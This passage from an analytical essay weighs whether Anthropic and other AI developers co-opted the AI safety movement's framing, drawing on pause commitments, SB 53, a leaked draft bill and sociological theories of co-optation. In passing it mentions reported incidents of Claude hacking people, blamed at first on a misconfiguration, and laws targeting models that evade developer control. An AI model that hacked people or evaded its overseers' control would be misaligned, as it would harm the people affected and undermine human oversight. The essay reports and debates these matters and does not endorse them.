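| Refusing the Department of War's terms | Government contracts, and its designation as a supply-chain risk | Very little, since Anthropic kept to its limit after the punishment |
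| Supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China | Sales in a large market | Export controls also slow Chinese competitors |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | The value of the stock | The gift does not make any model safer |

Amodei also listed the company's detailed safety reports and his June essay on AI policy, though these cost much less than turning away customers. He acknowledged that someone could find an ulterior motive for each item. Mowshowitz agrees that the actions were costly and doubts that any was a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

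Calvin's list included a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. That is true, but it rather supports Calvin's point, because a company's ordinary business is better evidence of its priorities than its exceptional sacrifices are. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked people. Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that explanation. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

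The "race to the top" can justify almost anything. If Anthropic's influence depends on having one of the best models, a bigger data centre becomes part of the safety plan. Outsiders can check one prediction, that competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices. Competitors did publish safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But OpenAI also copied Anthropic in adding an exception to its safety commitments in case competitors are less careful. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls this a "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster race encourages companies to loosen them again.

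Anthropic and its critics are also partly answering different questions. In September, when a departing researcher accused the company of gambling with people's lives, its spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That claim compares Anthropic with its competitors. The signers of the November statement were asking whether Anthropic is safe enough, which it might not be even if its safeguards were the best in the industry.

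### The argument that the frame won

Someone who thinks the movement won can argue from three premises.

1. The leading developers accept the movement's diagnosis.

Anthropic warns of existential risk in its prospectus. Its head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, wrote in 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

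A sceptic will say that such warnings are easy to make and vary with the audience. Nate Soares, writing on LessWrong as So8res (2026), complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed this. One evasive interview is weaker evidence than a prospectus. But developers have accepted the movement's account of the danger more fully than its account of who is responsible. The movement blames companies that race, while developers prefer to blame the race itself, or slow governments. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

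2. Developers built teams and tests around this diagnosis.

The best evidence against this premise comes from people who worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's decision to break up its Superalignment team within a year of forming it is further evidence.

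Coxon may be right about priorities, but a company can put safety second and still do a lot more of it than it would have without the movement. Much alignment work also improves products, so it would probably have happened anyway. Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for filters on biology questions, which make a chatbot less useful to some paying scientists.

3. Governments wrote the diagnosis into law.

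Fear of ChatGPT could explain why legislators passed laws, even without a movement, but not why the laws look as they do. Legislators alarmed only by ChatGPT might have written about lost jobs or cheating in schools. California's legislators wrote about models that evade their developers' control and required companies to publish safety frameworks, ideas that people in the movement had helped to develop. A better objection to the victory argument is that the laws let each developer choose its own limits. Defenders of the argument have to accept this, and can only reply that in 2022 no American state had any such law.

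If all three premises are right, most of the movement's diagnosis won. To claim the whole frame won, one would also have to show that developers or governments accepted its remedy.

### The argument that companies captured it

1. The movement's remedy included stopping, at least under some conditions.

The obvious objection is that the movement never agreed on this. Some of its members wanted to build AI carefully, and a few had stranger plans. Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore recalls that MIRI itself once had plans to build superintelligence first and use it to stop everyone else from building it, though it now works towards a global treaty.

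Yet the moderates also planned to stop if things went badly. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stand aside for a safer rival, and ARC Evals' scaling policies relied on developers pausing when safeguards fell behind. People in the movement disagreed about when developers should stop, but most thought developers should be ready to stop at some point.

2. Developers kept the diagnosis and dropped this remedy.

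Events in late 2026 complicate this premise. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of several frontier companies called for a slowdown in September. Amodei wrote that month that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and in November Anthropic delayed a training run. Anthropic also defends dropping its pledge, arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone.

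None of this binds anyone, though. When Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in October, he said that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz objects that by circulating a bill, a company shows Congress what it is asking for. Executives again recommend the remedy and occasionally practise it, but companies have not restored it as a commitment.

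3. Developers gained trust, recruits and influence from the movement's words.

Elmore argues that Anthropic popularised the view that people can only do AI safety research by building advanced AI. Idealistic young effective altruists wanted careers in technical safety more than anything, and they could use this view to justify ordinary work on making models more capable. Anthropic still uses its safety policy to defend its reputation. In September, seven months after removing the general pledge to pause, the company pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out "when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That description was not false, because the policy still contains two narrow promises to delay, but many readers would have imagined something stronger.

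Nobody has measured how much a reputation for safety helps AI companies attract investors or recruits. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering, the largest ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors may have paid that because businesses buy Claude, and some may have bought shares despite the warnings about extinction. A reputation for safety more plausibly attracts recruits, since a person who fears AI has more reason than a fund manager to care which company is careful. But recruits can also leave and speak out. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, and a researcher who had never joined a developer would probably not have drawn as much.

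4. These gains weakened the movement's demands.

The argument that a company co-opted the movement depends on the premise that the company weakened it, because gaining from a movement is not enough to co-opt it. According to Elmore, a self-proclaimed good company makes people reluctant to oppose the industry as a whole, and safety advocates who spare Anthropic end up helping all the other companies. Hendrycks reported that some groups agreed with the November statement but would not sign it.

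If those groups kept quiet because they depend on Anthropic's money or goodwill, that would be strong evidence of co-optation. But a group might have disliked signing beside accelerationists, or thought it unfair to single out one company. It might also have wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic to influence it, which is hard to tell apart from being co-opted.

Much of the movement has also become more demanding. MIRI once wanted to build superintelligence and now wants a treaty against it. The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature, later organised against his company. Activists in Vermont abandoned some of their own arguments after conservatives adopted them, but AI safety activists have not done the same. The evidence suggests that the companies divided the movement but did not silence it.

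### The view that the frame suited industry from the start

Many scholars of AI ethics would reject both arguments, because they think companies had no need to capture a frame that already suited them. If the greatest danger is a future machine, the people who build such machines have the most authority to discuss it. Under this frame, a company can also be a leader in safety while its current products do damage.

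Heidy Khlaaf applied this view to Anthropic after it dropped its pause commitment. In an article that the AI Now Institute excerpted, she said the company's policy had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She thought Anthropic was now shedding a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, and described the change as an announcement that the company was "open for business".

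The article also mentions that criminals have used Claude for fraud and malware, and recently to steal data from the Mexican government. These are present harms, but every developer also lists cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks. Testing a model for hacking ability helps guard against both kinds of harm, so the two sets of concerns overlap more than the criticism implies.

The history of legislation is a bigger problem for this view. If the frame had served the industry from the start, it should not have produced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that most of the industry fought. The view works better for the diagnosis alone. Companies accepted that quickly, and it flattered them by implying that their products would be enormously powerful, but most liked it much less once the movement attached audits and liability to it.

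### The reverse charge

Opponents of regulation make almost the opposite accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to achieve regulatory capture, and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. On this theory, a large company exaggerates the danger so that governments will impose rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

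Others direct the charge at the movement itself. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) introduces an essay from the magazine UnHerd about how philosophical thought experiments became proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. The essay opens with cybersecurity experts who had just found, with AI's help, two critical flaws in PHP, the code behind roughly two-thirds of the web. Halting AI development could leave defenders without better tools of this kind, a risk that people who call for a pause do not always consider.

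Sacks's theory has some merit, since SB 53 burdened Anthropic less than it burdened large developers without a safety framework. But the law's revenue threshold makes it poorly suited to hurting start-ups. Anthropic's confidential draft bill is also hard to explain as an attempt to overload competitors with rules, since it would have overridden state laws and made it difficult for the government to stop any company's model.

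The draft fits a different kind of regulatory capture, in which an industry secures weak rules for itself. This is roughly what Anthropic's critics in the movement suspect. They and Sacks can't both be right about the same bill, but they could be right about different bills, because a company may support rules it already meets and oppose rules that would make it change. Start-ups would think such a company wanted strict rules, while safety campaigners would think it wanted weak ones. The company could also sincerely believe in the danger, so neither charge shows that the warnings are false.

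### Companies founded by the movement's own members

The shared-origin objection is that a movement can't be captured by companies its members founded. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy before he started Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that many of the actions Calvin criticised follow from a theory the company has held for years. If so, Anthropic is one wing of the movement carrying out its plan, and the people who signed the November statement belong to another wing that always disliked it.

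Selznick's definition partly supports this, because Anthropic's founders were not outsiders whom the company absorbed to avert a threat. OpenAI comes closer to fitting it, because it gave a board seat to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy was offering help and was hardly a threat.

Selznick's own case also suggests that investors and customers could gradually change the priorities of a safety-minded company, just as farm interests changed the Tennessee Valley Authority. Commercial interests would then have co-opted the company, including its founders. The comparison is loose, since Selznick was writing about people who gain a place in an organisation's leadership, and customers can apply pressure without one.

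Origins matter less under Gamson's two measures, acceptance and new advantages. The result depends on which part of the movement one has in mind.

| Part of the movement | Do developers accept it? | What has it gained? | Gamson's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners for a halt, such as PauseAI | Mostly not | No halt | Collapse, so far |
| Advocates of tests and conditional pauses, such as METR | Yes; METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports | Tests, published frameworks and some laws, but not a lasting pledge to pause | Between full response and co-optation |
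| People who founded or joined developers | They are the developers | Money, computing power and authority for their own approach | The table does not apply |

The last row shows that the objection is partly right, because Gamson's table needs a separate challenger and opponent, and these people are both. But shared origins don't rule out capture by one wing at another's expense, just as a person who helps found a charity can still misuse its name. The objection refutes the claim that outsiders stole the movement's words, but leaves open whether the members who built companies used a common reputation for purposes the rest had not agreed to.

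### Facts, meanings and counterfactuals

Some of these disputes would end if the right documents became public, while others would continue even if everyone had read them.

| Disagreement | What it is about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic asks for weaker rules in private than in public | Facts | Its lobbyists' drafts and messages, of which the leaked bill is one |
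| Whether safety language brought it staff who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry | Facts | Surveys of current and former employees |
| Whether groups declined to sign because they depend on Anthropic | Facts | Their reasons and their sources of money |
| Whether keeping the diagnosis and dropping the remedy counts as capture | The meaning of "capture" | An agreed definition |
| Whether founders can capture their own movement | The meaning of "capture" | An agreed definition; Selznick's is less favourable to the charge than Gamson's |
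| Whether competitors would have written safety frameworks without Anthropic | What would have happened | The order in which companies acted, which is only suggestive |
| Whether AI would have advanced more slowly without Anthropic | What would have happened | Estimates of how much each company speeds up the others |
| Whether Anthropic could have helped to stop the race | What would have happened | A serious attempt to do it |

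The disagreements about what would have happened otherwise matter most to the people involved. Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing a world in which it is at the frontier with one in which less careful companies have the frontier to themselves. If those are the only two possibilities, the first is easy to prefer.

Elmore calls this a selective use of counterfactuals, because it leaves out what Anthropic could do to keep anyone from building superintelligence. The argument may also be wrong about what would have happened without Anthropic, since competitors respond to each other and the rest might have moved more slowly without one of the strongest companies. Amodei can answer that, at least until recently, governments showed little interest in stopping anyone, and that a company with no leading model would have had less influence over governments.

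Soares is not confident about whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But Soares is confident that a company that accepts this responsibility takes on an even greater one, to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. This standard is useful because it judges Anthropic on its politics, where it had choices even if it could not safely leave the race. SB 53 and the call for a slowdown count in its favour. The draft bill counts against it more heavily than the chip team or the computing deals do, because Anthropic was telling Congress what law it wanted, and that law would have made a dangerous model harder to stop.
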